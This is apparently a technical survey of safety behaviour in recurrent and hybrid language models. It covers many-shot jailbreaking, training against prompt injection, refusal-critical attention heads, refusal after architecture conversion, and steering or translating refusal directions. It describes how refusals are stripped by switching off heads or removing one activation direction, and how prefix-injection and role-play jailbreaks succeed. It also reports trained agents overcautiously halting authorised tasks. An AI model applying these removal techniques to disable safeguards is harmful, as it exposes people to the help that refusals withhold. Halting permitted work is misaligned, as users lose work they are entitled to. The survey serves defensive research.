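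Chen and colleagues interpret this as temporary fine-tuning, in which each example acts like one step of gradient descent on harmful data. Their derivation assumes this equivalence rather than proving it for a real model. It also averages the effect over the examples, so with a fixed step size it does not explain why more examples have a larger effect. But the interpretation fits the observed drift and applies naturally to recurrent layers, since Jiang and colleagues' one-layer Mamba takes approximate gradient steps and the delta rule takes exact ones.

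On this view, a fixed-size state could limit the attack. In Jiang and colleagues' model, each new example reduces the weight of all earlier ones. If 99% of the old estimate survives each new example, the latest 300 examples carry about 95% of the weight, however many came before them. An attacker who went from 300 examples to 1,000 would gain very little, and the straight line would level off. A transformer keeps every example in its cache, so the attack faces no comparable limit until the context is full.

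This limit might be too high to help, since 48 examples were enough against Llama 3.1 8B. A trained model can also learn to keep more than 99% of its state at each example, which would raise the limit further.

Weak recall would probably offer even less protection. The attack depends on the model inferring that the assistant always complies, not on retrieving any particular example. Every example repeats that pattern, and a pattern that recurs hundreds of times is about the easiest thing for a small memory to retain. Mamba's good results at inferring simple rules also suggest that weak recall would offer little protection.

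A bias towards recent text could help attackers or defenders. It would give the attacker's examples more influence than a system prompt at the start, although refusals learned in training would not fade, because they are in the model's weights and not in its state. It would also strengthen a defence that adds text after the attack. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two commercial models, Chen and colleagues report that adding one fixed example of a refusal after the harmful request substantially reduces the attack's success rate. The same defence might work better in a recurrent model if the most recent example has more influence there.

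An attack that exploits in-context learning should work on hybrids roughly as it does on transformers, because hybrids' attention layers keep all the examples in the prompt available. Hybrids also did well on most tests of in-context learning.

There appears to be no published test of many-shot jailbreaking on a recurrent or hybrid model. Ackerman and Panickssery's measurements would be easy to repeat on Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid. A researcher would compare the slopes of the two lines and check whether the hybrid's levels off first. The test would also need a harmless task with the same number of examples, as Ackerman and Panickssery included, because a model that learns less from any long prompt might resist the attack for that reason alone.

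### Training hybrids to resist prompt injection

The evidence is better on whether a safety training method developed for transformers also works on hybrids. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) trained three models to resist injections hidden in the emails, web pages and other material that an AI agent reads through its tools. Gemma 4 12B is a transformer, while Nemotron 3 Nano and Qwen3.8-27B are hybrids, although the study was not designed to compare architectures.

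The model generates its own training data. A frozen copy invents small tasks with simulated tools, solves them, and writes injections to insert into the tools' outputs. A second copy then learns to behave as if the injections were not there. At each token i of the original solution, training minimises

KL(q_i ‖ p(· | h_i′))

The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. q_i is the frozen copy's probabilities for the next token after reading the clean text, and p is the trained copy's probabilities after reading h_i′, which is the same text with or without the injections. If the divergence is zero in both cases, the injections have no effect on the model's predictions, and its ordinary behaviour hasn't changed either. This objective uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it has no obvious need for an attention mechanism.

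The table gives attack success rates on two benchmarks of agents using tools.

| Model | Type | AgentDojo, before | AgentDojo, after | AgentDyn, before | AgentDyn, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | Transformer | 39.5% | 1.0% | 53.4% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Hybrid | 11.7% | 0.5% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Hybrid | 5.8% | 0.9% | 4.2% | 0.1% |

All three models ended below 2% on both benchmarks. They lost little ordinary ability in training. Without any attack, the share of AgentDojo tasks that Gemma completed fell from 84.5% to 83.5%, and Nemotron's rose from 48.5% to 50.2%. Nemotron lost 3.5 points on one other test of tool use and gained 2.8 on another. Dhouib and colleagues report that Qwen3.8 kept its abilities too.

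On a third benchmark, InjecAgent, the order before training is reversed, with the basic attack succeeding against Nemotron 26.7% of the time and against Gemma 1.0%. The rates before training therefore don't establish that hybrids are naturally more resistant. Nemotron's low rate on AgentDojo may partly reflect limited ability, since it completed fewer than half of its users' tasks and may also have failed at some of the attackers' tasks.

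An earlier method, SecAlign++, gave less even results. It trains a model to prefer responses that ignore the injection over responses that follow it. On AgentDojo, it lowered the attack success rate to 1.1% for Gemma and 4.0% for Nemotron. Gemma's share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 7 percentage points, while Nemotron's didn't fall. The comparison covers only one model of each type, and the two weren't matched, so these differences could easily reflect the models' earlier training.

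Side effects also appeared in both architectures. After the older kinds of training, Gemma and Nemotron sometimes stopped partway through a user-authorised task when the next step depended on information from a tool. In one case, the original model looked up a verification code and completed a password change, while the trained model stopped at that step and asked the user for the code. Dhouib and colleagues suggest that the models had learned not to rely on any guidance in a tool's output. The researchers designed many of their training tasks to require such guidance.

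One simple defence, repeating the user's task after the untrusted material, seemed to help the hybrid, Nemotron, more than Gemma. On AgentDojo, it reduced the attack success rate by 46% for Nemotron (from 11.7% to 6.3%) and by 14% for Gemma (from 39.5% to 34.1%). On AgentDyn, it reduced Nemotron's rate by about a third and slightly raised Gemma's. This would be expected if a recurrent state benefits from a fresh copy of the instruction, but comparing two unmatched models can't establish the cause. The repetition also made both models worse at ordinary tool use. Nemotron's score on a test of workplace tasks fell from 21.3 to 12.9.

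All these attacks were static, meaning nobody adapted them to the trained models. A success rate below 2% therefore does not show how the models would fare against someone who kept trying new attacks.

### If safety depends on a few attention heads

RAISED changes a model's behaviour without specifying which parts should produce it. Other research suggests that in some transformers, refusals depend heavily on a small share of the attention heads. A hybrid has softmax attention in only some of its layers, so its refusals might depend on even fewer heads or work differently.

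Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, looked for these heads in four transformers. They started from the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. They scored each head by how much it contributes along this direction:

s_h = |O_h · r| / ‖r‖

O_h is the head's output at the last token of the prompt, and r is the refusal direction. The researchers then switched off the highest-scoring heads for each harmful request. Switching off 50 of Llama 3 8B's 1,024 heads was enough to make it give detailed answers to requests it had refused. The most important heads were mainly in the middle and upper layers, and many of the same heads ranked highly for different requests. Several kinds of jailbreak also reduced these heads' contribution without anyone modifying the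 model's internals.

According to *SafeSeek* (2026), an earlier team reached a similar conclusion by measuring how much a model's probability of refusing falls when each head is removed. But *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that removing up to 20 supposed safety heads almost never turned a refusal into compliance. The results could differ because Huang and colleagues removed more heads and chose them separately for each request, while the later study ranked heads by their average over 200 requests.

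Refusal also depends on feed-forward networks, not only on attention heads. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 pairs of models before and after post-training. Even before post-training, attention outputs clearly indicated whether a request was harmful, especially in early layers. Post-training mostly strengthened a later step, in which feed-forward networks make refusal more likely through what they add to the residual stream. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it.

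Weng and colleagues tested this account by editing activations. They gave a model a harmless request but inserted attention outputs recorded on a harmful one. In a second version, they also reset some later feed-forward networks to their original outputs. The table gives the number of refusals per 100 harmless requests when the models answered without reasoning first.

| Model | No change | Attention outputs from a harmful request | Feed-forward outputs also reset |
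|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (hybrid) | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In the transformers, the inserted outputs caused extra refusals, and resetting the feed-forward networks removed most of those refusals. In Qwen3.5-9B, the inserted outputs did not change the number of refusals. They did shift the model's internal preference for refusing, but resetting the feed-forward networks removed only 11% to 19% of that shift, compared with 64% to 87% in the transformers.

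Qwen3.5-9B's token mixers are mostly Gated DeltaNet layers, so this may mean that hybrids produce refusals differently. But it is only one model, and it already refused far more harmless requests before the edit, which suggests different safety training. The layers the researchers chose to edit may also have suited it less well. Telling these explanations apart would require a matched pair of models.

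Refusals may depend on softmax attention heads, and hybrids vary widely in how many they have. A 32-layer hybrid with attention in a quarter of its layers and 32 heads in each would have 256, a quarter of Llama 3 8B's 1,024. Kimi K3 has 24 attention layers with 96 heads each, or 2,304, more than twice as many as Llama 3 8B, even though most of its layers are recurrent.

A small hybrid could be fragile if its safety depended on so few heads. Training that damages attention, as reasoning training did in Zhou and colleagues' hybrids, might then weaken refusals as well as recall, particularly when a harmful request comes early in a long prompt. This is conjecture, and there is good reason to doubt that attention heads are essential, because Falcon Mamba has none and still refuses most harmful requests that don't use a jailbreak. Recurrent heads can evidently produce refusals too, at least in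 short prompts.

Huang and colleagues also propose a way to spread refusals over more heads. At each training step, they switch off a random set of heads, so the model can't rely on any particular few. This did spread refusals more widely in the transformers they tested, and it made several jailbreaks less effective. Developers could apply the same idea to recurrent heads, but Huang and colleagues tested only transformers.

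### Do refusals survive conversion from a transformer?

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers often make recurrent and hybrid models by converting a transformer. They replace some or all of its attention layers, keep most of the other weights, and train the result to imitate the original. *RADLADS* (2025) comes with open-source code that lets anyone convert a transformer to linear attention. If conversion weakens refusals, someone who only wants a cheaper model could release an unsafe one without realising it.

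No published experiment appears to measure refusals before and after a transformer is converted to another architecture. The available studies mostly convert base models, which have had no safety training. In *Attention to Mamba*, for example, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues at Apple (2026) converted a one-billion-parameter Pythia transformer into a model with no attention layers. They trained linear attention layers to imitate the original attention layers, used these as the starting point for Mamba layers, and then trained further. The converted model predicted text almost as well as the original, with a perplexity of 14.01 against 13.86 (lower is better), but it lagged on some tasks that rely on recall.

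A model can predict text well and still have lost a specific behaviour. Bao (2026), in *Stuck on "A"*, replaced 21 of the 28 attention layers in a small Qwen3 base model with KDA. After training on ordinary text, the hybrid's predictions were close to the original's. But it scored only 28.8% on C-Eval, a multiple-choice test in Chinese, where the original scored about 50.6% and guessing would score 25%.

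To find out why, Bao asked the hybrid 161 other questions four times each, moving the answers to different letters each time. The hybrid chose "A" 81% of the time, and for 106 of the questions it gave the same letter all four times. It had largely stopped connecting its answers to the letters. Bao then trained it for another 1,000 steps, mainly on multiple-choice questions that the original model could answer, and its C-Eval score rose to 41.3%. So much of the knowledge had survived the conversion, but the hybrid hadn't been able to use it to answer multiple-choice questions.

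Refusals could be vulnerable in the same way. Ordinary web text contains few harmful requests followed by a refusal, just as it contains few multiple-choice questions in the right format. A converted model could imitate the original closely on such text and still lose its refusals. Bao's repair suggests that adding harmful requests and the original model's refusals to the conversion data could help.

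Models can also be given safety training after conversion. Bao gave the repaired hybrid a persona through fine-tuning and preference training, and its benchmark scores hardly changed. This shows that at least one kind of post-training can work on a converted model. But Bao also lists unstable refusals as a limitation, because whether the model refuses can change when its answers are sampled at random. With only one model of 0.6 billion parameters and no transformer trained in the same way for comparison, we can't tell whether the conversion caused this.

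Imitation training can weaken refusals even when the architecture stays the same. Li and colleagues compared two transformers, Llama 3.1 70B and a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the outputs of its own reasoning model. When they added misleading reasoning to the end of harmful requests, the attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time against the original and 58.6% of the time against the fine-tuned version.

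A convincing test would therefore need three models: a transformer that has learned to refuse, a hybrid converted from it, and a copy of the transformer that keeps its attention layers but goes through the same imitation training as the hybrid. If both the hybrid and the copy refused less often than the original, the training would be the cause. If only the hybrid did, the new layers would be the likely cause.

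## Can their behaviour be steered with the same vectors?

Developers steer transformers by adding a vector to a model's internal activations while it runs. The same method works on recurrent models and on at least two hybrids. But each model represents an idea along its own direction, so a vector that makes one model refuse won't usefully steer another until someone recomputes or translates it.

The strongest evidence concerns refusal. Falcon Mamba, RWKV-6 and the hybrid Zamba2 all answered many more harmful requests once researchers removed a single direction from their activations. Adding the direction to make the models refuse more worked less reliably. These models have about 7 billion parameters, and none uses the Gated DeltaNet or KDA layers found in many current hybrids.

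### How a steering vector works

To build a steering vector for sycophancy, a researcher runs a model on pairs of texts that differ only in their endings, one flattering and one honest. At a chosen layer, the researcher records the activations h and subtracts one group's average from the other's:

v = mean(h, flattering) − mean(h, honest)

When the model answers a new prompt, the researcher adds a multiple of v at that layer:

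h′ = h + c v

A positive c should make the model more sycophantic and a negative c less so. If the two averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), v would be (2, 0), and steering with c = 0.5 would turn an activation of (2, 4) into (3, 4).

Averaging cancels whatever varies at random, such as the topics of the questions, but keeps every consistent difference between the two groups. If the flattering answers were always longer, v would also push the model towards longer answers.

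The refusal direction is a steering vector computed from harmful and harmless requests. According to *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding it makes transformers refuse even harmless requests, and that subtracting or removing it suppresses their refusals of harmful ones.

Neither formula involves attention, so a researcher can apply both to any model with a residual stream. The effect could still differ between architectures, because later layers process the altered activations differently.

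### First tests on Mamba and RWKV

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose ran an early steering test in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024). They compared Mamba 2.8b with BTLM 3b, a transformer of similar size. Both were pretrained on the SlimPajama dataset, and the researchers fine-tuned both on the same chat data. They also compared RWKV-v5 7b with Llama 2 7b.

The test covered seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility, hallucination, preference for immediate reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. Each question had two answers, A and B, one of which showed the behaviour. One question asked whether the model would consent to a change that made it use more slang. The researchers computed the vectors from activations at the answer letter, then measured how much steering changed the probability that the model chose the answer showing the behaviour.

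The largest shift in Mamba was about 0.15, for survival instinct, and the largest in BTLM was about 0.2, for hallucination. With a shift of 0.15, a model that chose an answer 50% of the time would choose it 65% of the time. Refusal and sycophancy barely changed in either model, so the weak result for refusal was not specific to Mamba.

At 7 billion parameters, steering had a smaller effect on RWKV than on Llama 2 for some behaviours, again including refusal and sycophancy. But RWKV responded more predictably. In Llama 2, stronger steering did not always produce a larger change in the same direction.

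These differences are weak evidence about the effect of architecture. The researchers did not scale the vectors to a common length, and activations differ in size between models, so the same multiplier could change one model's activations proportionally more than another's. For each multiplier, they also reported the layer where steering worked best, which makes all the effects look larger than a developer would get from one fixed layer. And RWKV and Llama 2 were trained differently. The experiments do show that steering can influence a recurrent model's answers about as much as a similar transformer's, at least on multiple-choice questions.

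### Steering through the recurrent state

Recurrent models can also be steered through their recurrent state. Paulo and colleagues computed a vector for this state in the same way, by subtracting the average state for one behaviour from the average state for its opposite. Adding this vector also changed the answers of both Mamba and RWKV.

The researchers had expected the compressed state to make steering easier. Using both vectors together did slightly increase the effect in most cases, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. For survival instinct in Mamba, the combination worked slightly worse than one vector alone.

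The researchers suggest that ordinary steering already changes the state. Suppose a layer's recurrent update keeps 90% of the state at each token, and a vector added lower in the network increases what the layer writes by 1 each time. The state shifts by 1 after the first token, 1.9 after the second and 2.71 after the third, and the shift eventually approaches 10. If the state vector pushes in a similar direction, it adds little new.

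Paulo and colleagues normally added the activation vector at every token during generation, but they could steer with the state vector by adding it once, just before the response began. After one such edit, RWKV responded in French to a request for a story about dogs. The edit itself should fade as the state updates, but once the model has written some French, that text makes it more likely to continue in French.

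Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, edited newer models too, including Mamba-3 and Nemotron 3.5, a hybrid with 30 billion parameters. They tried to replace one concept with another, such as Canada with Brazil, and checked whether the new word appeared among the model's five most likely next tokens.

An existing method swaps how much of each concept an activation contains. This backfires wherever the activation already contains more of the target. Wang and Reid's version always moves towards the target:

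x′ = x + |x·a| (b − a)

Here x is an activation or state, a is the direction for the original concept and b is the direction for its replacement. The swap had a 21% success rate on Nemotron, which rose to 100% when the researchers edited the residual stream and the state together. On Mamba-2 the rate rose from 34% to 99%. On Pythia, a transformer with no recurrent state to edit, it rose from 61% to 75%. The methods made edits of different sizes, so these figures don't show that recurrent models are easier to steer.

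Getting a model to name a concept is also easier than getting it to use one. Wang and Reid tested this by replacing a country that the model had to infer, such as Brazil, with Mexico. The model should then have given Spanish as the language, but it often answered "Mexico". On Mamba-3, editing only the state produced the intended answer in 16 of 90 trials, while editing both the state and the residual stream never did. Combining the two edits can therefore cancel the benefit of one, and they don't know why.

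In another experiment, Wang and Reid inserted a concept and asked the model to report it, supplying the beginning of a positive answer. Nemotron named the concept in 93 of 99 trials when they inserted it into the state, and in none when they inserted it into the residual stream. Mamba-3 named it in 49 of 101 trials when it was inserted into the state and in 6 when it was inserted into the residual stream. Mamba-1 never named it. Editing the state can therefore have effects that editing the residual stream does not, even in a hybrid with attention layers. They did not test refusals or other safety behaviours.

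### Steering that improves capability

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, instead use steering to relieve a bottleneck, a layer where a lot of information passes through a small part of the network. They multiply the model's existing activations rather than adding a direction for a particular behaviour.

The researchers found such a bottleneck in one of the last few layers of a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. They looked there for activations that varied strongly with the input and whose removal made next-token predictions worse. They multiplied the most important ones by five and some others by two. They chose these factors using general text, then applied them unchanged to every benchmark.

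Across seven state space models and six benchmarks, performance improved by 8.27% on average. The benefit may be smaller in larger models. On the long-context test RULER, the average score rose by 5.8 percentage points for the 130-million-parameter Mamba, but by only 1.9 points at 1.4 billion parameters and 1.7 at 2.8 billion.

These experiments measure capability, so they don't show whether steering would make a model more or less likely to refuse. The instruction-following benchmark IFEval is the closest to a test of safety behaviour, and its results are inconsistent. Mohan and colleagues report a gain of 17.5% for Mamba, but in a separate comparison of layers, the model scored 72.5% both with and without steering.

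### Translating a refusal direction between models

A refusal direction is a list of numbers, and the thousandth number in Llama has no particular connection to the thousandth in Falcon Mamba. Bosco and Srinivasan found that the refusal directions of two models were almost perpendicular when compared without translating between them. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that a direction from a diffusion model, which generates text by filling in masked words, had no effect when researchers applied it directly to an ordinary language model.

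Bosco and Srinivasan looked for a rotation that would translate between models. They ran the same harmful and harmless prompts through both and recorded each prompt's activations. They then chose the rotation R that made the source model's activations, X_s, match the target's, X_t, as closely as possible:

R = the rotation that minimises ‖R X_s − X_t‖

This is like turning one map of a city until its landmarks line up with those on another. A rotation preserves every distance and angle, so it can't force a match by stretching the map. A more flexible transformation could, and when the researchers tried one, it sometimes made even a random direction resemble the target's refusal direction.

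The researchers first checked whether a harm detector from one model still worked in the other after rotation. On prompts with closely matched wording, a detector from Llama 3.1 separated harmful from harmless requests perfectly in Falcon Mamba. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, pairing each request with a different one, the detector did worse than guessing.

A harder test left one category of harm out of the fitting and used it only for evaluation. The translated detector and Falcon Mamba's own detector did well on the same categories and worse on the same one, discrimination, where they scored 0.75 and 0.78 respectively (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

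Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the models share a representation of refusal that differs only by a rotation. Their controls don't fully establish this. The difference between harmful and harmless requests was probably the strongest pattern in the prompts they used for fitting. A rotation that aligns those two groups across models will also nearly align the models' refusal directions, even if the models have little else in common. The control that randomly mismatches prompts pairs many harmful ones with harmless ones, so it would fail whether or not the models share a representation of refusal. A stricter control would mismatch prompts only within each group.

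The harder test leaves the same doubt. The researchers argue that a translation that had merely found Falcon Mamba's own direction would not reproduce that direction's pattern of successes and failures. But such a translation would produce nearly the same detector as Falcon Mamba's own direction, so the two detectors should succeed and fail in the same cases.

Another experiment gives better evidence that knowledge carries over from one model to another. The researchers used only 64 labelled prompts for Falcon Mamba. They computed one direction from those prompts alone and used the same prompts to translate another direction from Llama. They tested both on a category of harm that the 64 prompts didn't cover. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the translated direction caught 74.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 62.8% for the direction computed from Falcon Mamba alone. This experiment used the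 more flexible translation, so it supports the idea that the models share structure but doesn't show that a rotation captures it.

### Does refusal depend on this direction?

A direction can indicate whether a request is harmful without influencing the answer. To test for influence, Bosco and Srinivasan removed the translated direction from each target model's activations and gave the model harmful requests with no jailbreak. As a control, they did the same with a random direction made perpendicular to the target's refusal direction. An automated judge decided whether each response gave harmful help.

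| Target model, and where the researchers intervened | Source of direction | Attack success, unedited | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba | Llama 3.1 | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon Mamba | Mistral-7B | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6 | Llama 3.1 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba layers | Llama 3.1 | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | Llama 3.1 | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

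Removing the translated direction from Falcon Mamba quadrupled attack success, and the responses were coherent. Removing the model's own refusal direction had about the same effect, with attack success of 41.5%, as expected given that the two directions were almost identical. The test therefore adds little evidence for a shared representation, but it does show that refusals in a model without attention can depend heavily on one direction, as they do in transformers.

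The evidence for RWKV-6 is weaker. A random direction raised attack success from 3.0% to 32.3%, more than half of the increase that the refusal direction caused. RWKV-6 seems sensitive to almost any change at that point in the network. Some of the random direction's measured effect may also come from errors by the judge. Two human raters who didn't know which condition a response came from found harmful help in 60.7% of responses after the refusal direction was removed and in 5.9% after the random edit, but those figures cover only 28 and 17 responses.

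In Zamba2, the direction had far more influence in the Mamba layers than in the attention layers, where the difference from the random control could be due to chance. Zamba2's refusals therefore appear to depend more on its recurrent layers, which is relevant to the worry that a hybrid's refusals might depend on its few attention heads. The researchers suggest that this is because there are more Mamba layers. Zamba2 has them throughout the network but applies attention at only 13 points, using two shared sets of weights. By their estimate, the Mamba layers carry about seven times as much refusal-related signal in total. They didn't test this explanation directly, and the edits to the two kinds of layer weren't matched in strength.

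People already strip refusals from open-weight transformers. Replacing attention with recurrence evidently doesn't prevent this, and Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge that their work could make it easier in other architectures.

### Why the source of the direction mattered

Bosco and Srinivasan reliably strengthened refusals with a direction computed from a layer's output before the layer adds that output to the residual stream. A direction computed from the residual stream itself usually made the text incoherent.

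The researchers separated two possible causes by varying where the direction came from and where they added it, while keeping the steering strength the same. The prompts used a jailbreak called prefix injection, which tries to make the model begin its response by agreeing. Without steering, the jailbreak succeeded about 98% of the time on both models.

| Source of the direction | Where the researchers added it | Falcon Mamba | Mistral-7B |
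|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh output | Fresh output | 6% | 15% |
| Fresh output | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

The first two rows barely differ, so where the vector was added mattered little. In Falcon Mamba, each block adds a single output to the residual stream, so adding the vector just before or just after that step necessarily gives the same sum. The comparison is more informative in Mistral, where a feed-forward network comes between the two points, and the difference there was small enough to be due to chance.

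Steering with the direction in the last row turned most of Falcon Mamba's responses into repetitive nonsense. The judge counted these as compliance, so the 100% doesn't mean that steering made the model helpful to attackers.

The residual stream contains the sum of all earlier layers' outputs, which may explain why its direction works badly. Suppose earlier layers separate harmful from harmless requests by 10 units along a topic direction, and the current layer adds a difference of 1 unit along a refusal direction. The average difference in the residual stream then mostly reflects topic. A push along it large enough to cause refusal would move the activations ten times as far along the topic direction.

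The researchers have some evidence that the residual stream mixes refusal with other behaviours. A role-play jailbreak, which gets a model to take on a character, shifts the model's activations in a particular direction. In Mistral's residual stream, this direction overlapped strongly with the refusal direction (a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical), but at the attention output the two were nearly perpendicular (−0.11). Steering the model towards refusal in the residual stream could therefore also push it further into character.

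Steering can also work with outputs that don't come from a token mixer. In Mistral, a direction from the feed-forward networks reduced attack success from 100% to 0%, and the text remained coherent. Falcon Mamba has no separate feed-forward networks, but each Mamba layer passes some of its current input to its output, bypassing the state. Steering only this part reduced attack success from 100% to 17.5%, although the model also refused many more harmless requests. In each case, the output is a new contribution from a single layer.

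### How this fits earlier work on transformers

Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream of transformers that controls refusal, and later researchers have used the same approach. Bosco and Srinivasan's main claim, that a direction from the summed stream doesn't control refusal, appears to contradict this, but their more detailed measurements largely resolve the conflict.

The main experiments used fairly strong pushes. Activations in the residual stream are much larger than a single layer's output (about 28 times larger in Mistral), so a push set as a fraction of their size is much stronger there. Directions from the residual stream began to work at smaller fractions. In Llama 3.1, a push equal to 5% of the activation's size reduced attack success from 27.5% to 7.5% and the text stayed coherent, but at 15% none of the text was coherent.

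In that comparison, the direction from Llama's attention output did no better, with a best result of 20% when the text stayed fully coherent. Each figure comes from only 40 prompts, so the difference may be chance, but the comparison shows that a residual direction can control refusals in a transformer if the push is small enough.

Directions from the residual stream had less effect in the other models. At 5% strength, attack success on Falcon Mamba fell from 100% to 82.5%. In RWKV-6, the residual direction had no useful effect even when the push was four times as large as the activations. A researcher who tried only the residual stream might wrongly conclude that RWKV-6 has no refusal direction.

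Differences in method could also matter. Bosco and Srinivasan average activations over the prompt. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) follows Arditi and colleagues in taking activations from particular marker tokens, where a model may represent its decision to refuse more clearly than in an average over the whole request.

The purpose of the steering differed too. A harmless request doesn't counteract steering towards refusal, but a jailbreak pushes the model to comply, so overcoming it may take stronger steering. Stronger steering is less likely to work if the direction is mixed with other information.

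The evidence suggests that a layer's output, before it is added to the residual stream, is a more reliable place to look for a refusal direction than the stream itself, especially in a recurrent model. But the residual stream can also work. Paulo and colleagues took their activation vectors from the residual stream, which might be one reason the vectors had so little effect on refusal.

### Strengthening refusals as a defence

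Bosco and Srinivasan used the refusal direction as a defence. A detector first checks the prompt for harmful content. If it finds any, the system adds the refusal direction throughout the response. Otherwise, the model runs as usual. The table shows how often prefix injection succeeded with and without the defence.

| Model | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba | 98.0% | 5.0% |
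| Mistral-7B | 98.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Zamba2, steering attention layers | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Zamba2, steering Mamba layers | 31.7% | 5.0% |

The defence worked to some extent on every architecture, but it depended on the detector that checks the prompt. When the researchers steered every response without this check, Falcon Mamba refused 86% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with 12% normally.

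Once a system has detected a harmful prompt, it could return a fixed refusal without running the model. The researchers tested this on Falcon Mamba, and it stopped prefix injection as well as steering did. On a difficult set of harmless requests, the system refused 47.5% with the fixed refusal and 46.3% with steering, so steering offered almost no benefit. The researchers present the steering defence mainly as further evidence that the direction influences refusal.

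Steering also failed on longer responses. The main results cover only the first 64 tokens, or a few sentences. When Falcon Mamba wrote 256 tokens, steering at the same strength left attack success at 17.5%, and only about one response in ten was coherent. Weaker steering kept the text coherent but didn't stop the attack, and no tested strength did both. The researchers didn't report the same test on the transformers, so the problem may not be specific to recurrence.

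Role-play attacks were harder to stop. On Falcon Mamba, the defence reduced their success rate from 81.5% to 30.0%. The model often began with a disclaimer, then returned to its character and complied. Adding a second direction to suppress the character reduced the rate to 17.5%, but this combination didn't work on RWKV-6 or Zamba2. On Mistral, strengthening refusal alone raised the success rate of role-play attacks from 63.5% to 78.0%. A steering method that works against one jailbreak can therefore fail or backfire against another, in transformers as well as recurrent models.

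Steering with a refusal direction also can't make up for missing safety training. In Codestral Mamba, a Mamba-2 model for programming, activations differed clearly between harmful and harmless requests, but the model rarely refused either kind. Steering never made it refuse, and as the researchers increased the steering strength, its text broke down first. The same limitation may have affected Paulo and colleagues' smaller models, which had only general chat training.

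### What could change in newer hybrids

Bosco and Srinivasan didn't test a hybrid with delta-rule layers, such as Qwen3.5 or Kimi K3. Those models also have layers that add to a residual stream, so they probably have a refusal direction. It is harder to predict how they would respond to steering along that direction.

The delta rule could limit the effect of steering on the state. Suppose a vector increases every value a head writes for a certain key by 1, and the write strength is 0.5. The value the head returns for this key rises by 0.5 after the first write and by a total of 0.75 after the second. The increase levels off at 1 because the head subtracts the value already stored for the key from each new value before writing. In plain linear attention with no decay, the same vector would add another 1 at every write. A delta-rule layer may therefore be harder to steer too strongly. A one-time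 edit to its state might also fade sooner, because each later write to the same key would correct part of it.

K3's Attention Residuals weight earlier layers' outputs selectively, so a vector added to one layer's output could reach later layers more strongly or weakly than the developer intended, and its strength could vary from token to token.

Many of these newer models also reason at length before answering, and *Beyond a Single Direction* reports that this reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal. If a refusal direction has little effect on a recent hybrid, researchers would need to repeat the test without the reasoning before attributing the result to the recurrent layers.

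## Do tools that read a model's activations still work?

Tools that read a model's activations mostly still work. Researchers have used tools built for transformers on Mamba, RWKV and several current hybrids, including Kimi K3. This is expected because the tools read the residual stream, which all these models have. But a recurrent model could have stored information there in a form that simple tools can't read.

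The recurrent state is harder to read than the residual stream. It is stored separately, so tools for the residual stream detect the state's contents only after a layer has read them out. WriteSAE, a method designed for the recurrent state, works on some small models and fails on others.

### Decoding a prediction at each layer

A language model makes its final prediction by normalising the last residual vector and multiplying it by an unembedding matrix W_U, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The last vector is the vector at some earlier layer, h_ℓ, plus everything that later layers add. The logit lens leaves out the later additions:

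LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) W_U

This gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer ℓ. It is often poor, because middle layers may represent information differently from the last one. The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned matrix and offset for each layer:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction, so it requires no labeled examples.

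Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and for RWKV-v4 with 3 billion. They compared these lenses with ones for Pythia transformers trained on the same dataset. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at each layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

In Mamba's earliest layers, unlike those of the other models, even the tuned lens mostly returned the token the model had just read instead of a guess at the next one. Mamba's embeddings are tied, meaning that it uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and final vectors into token scores. A vector that the early layers have barely changed therefore scores highest for the token it came from. Mamba's tuned lenses were also less accurate than the other models' at the same relative depth, and the researchers suspect the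 same cause. Tying is independent of recurrence, so a transformer with tied embeddings should show a similar pattern.

On any architecture, a tuned lens has a drawback as a safety tool: it learns to predict the final output, so it can miss an intermediate result that the model computes but doesn't write down. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, contrast it with the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change to an activation would affect the output on average. Their trained lenses now cover the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, but they studied only transformers. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) uses Jacobian lenses on two hybrids, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-27B. In the larger one, 48 of the 64 layers are Gated DeltaNet.

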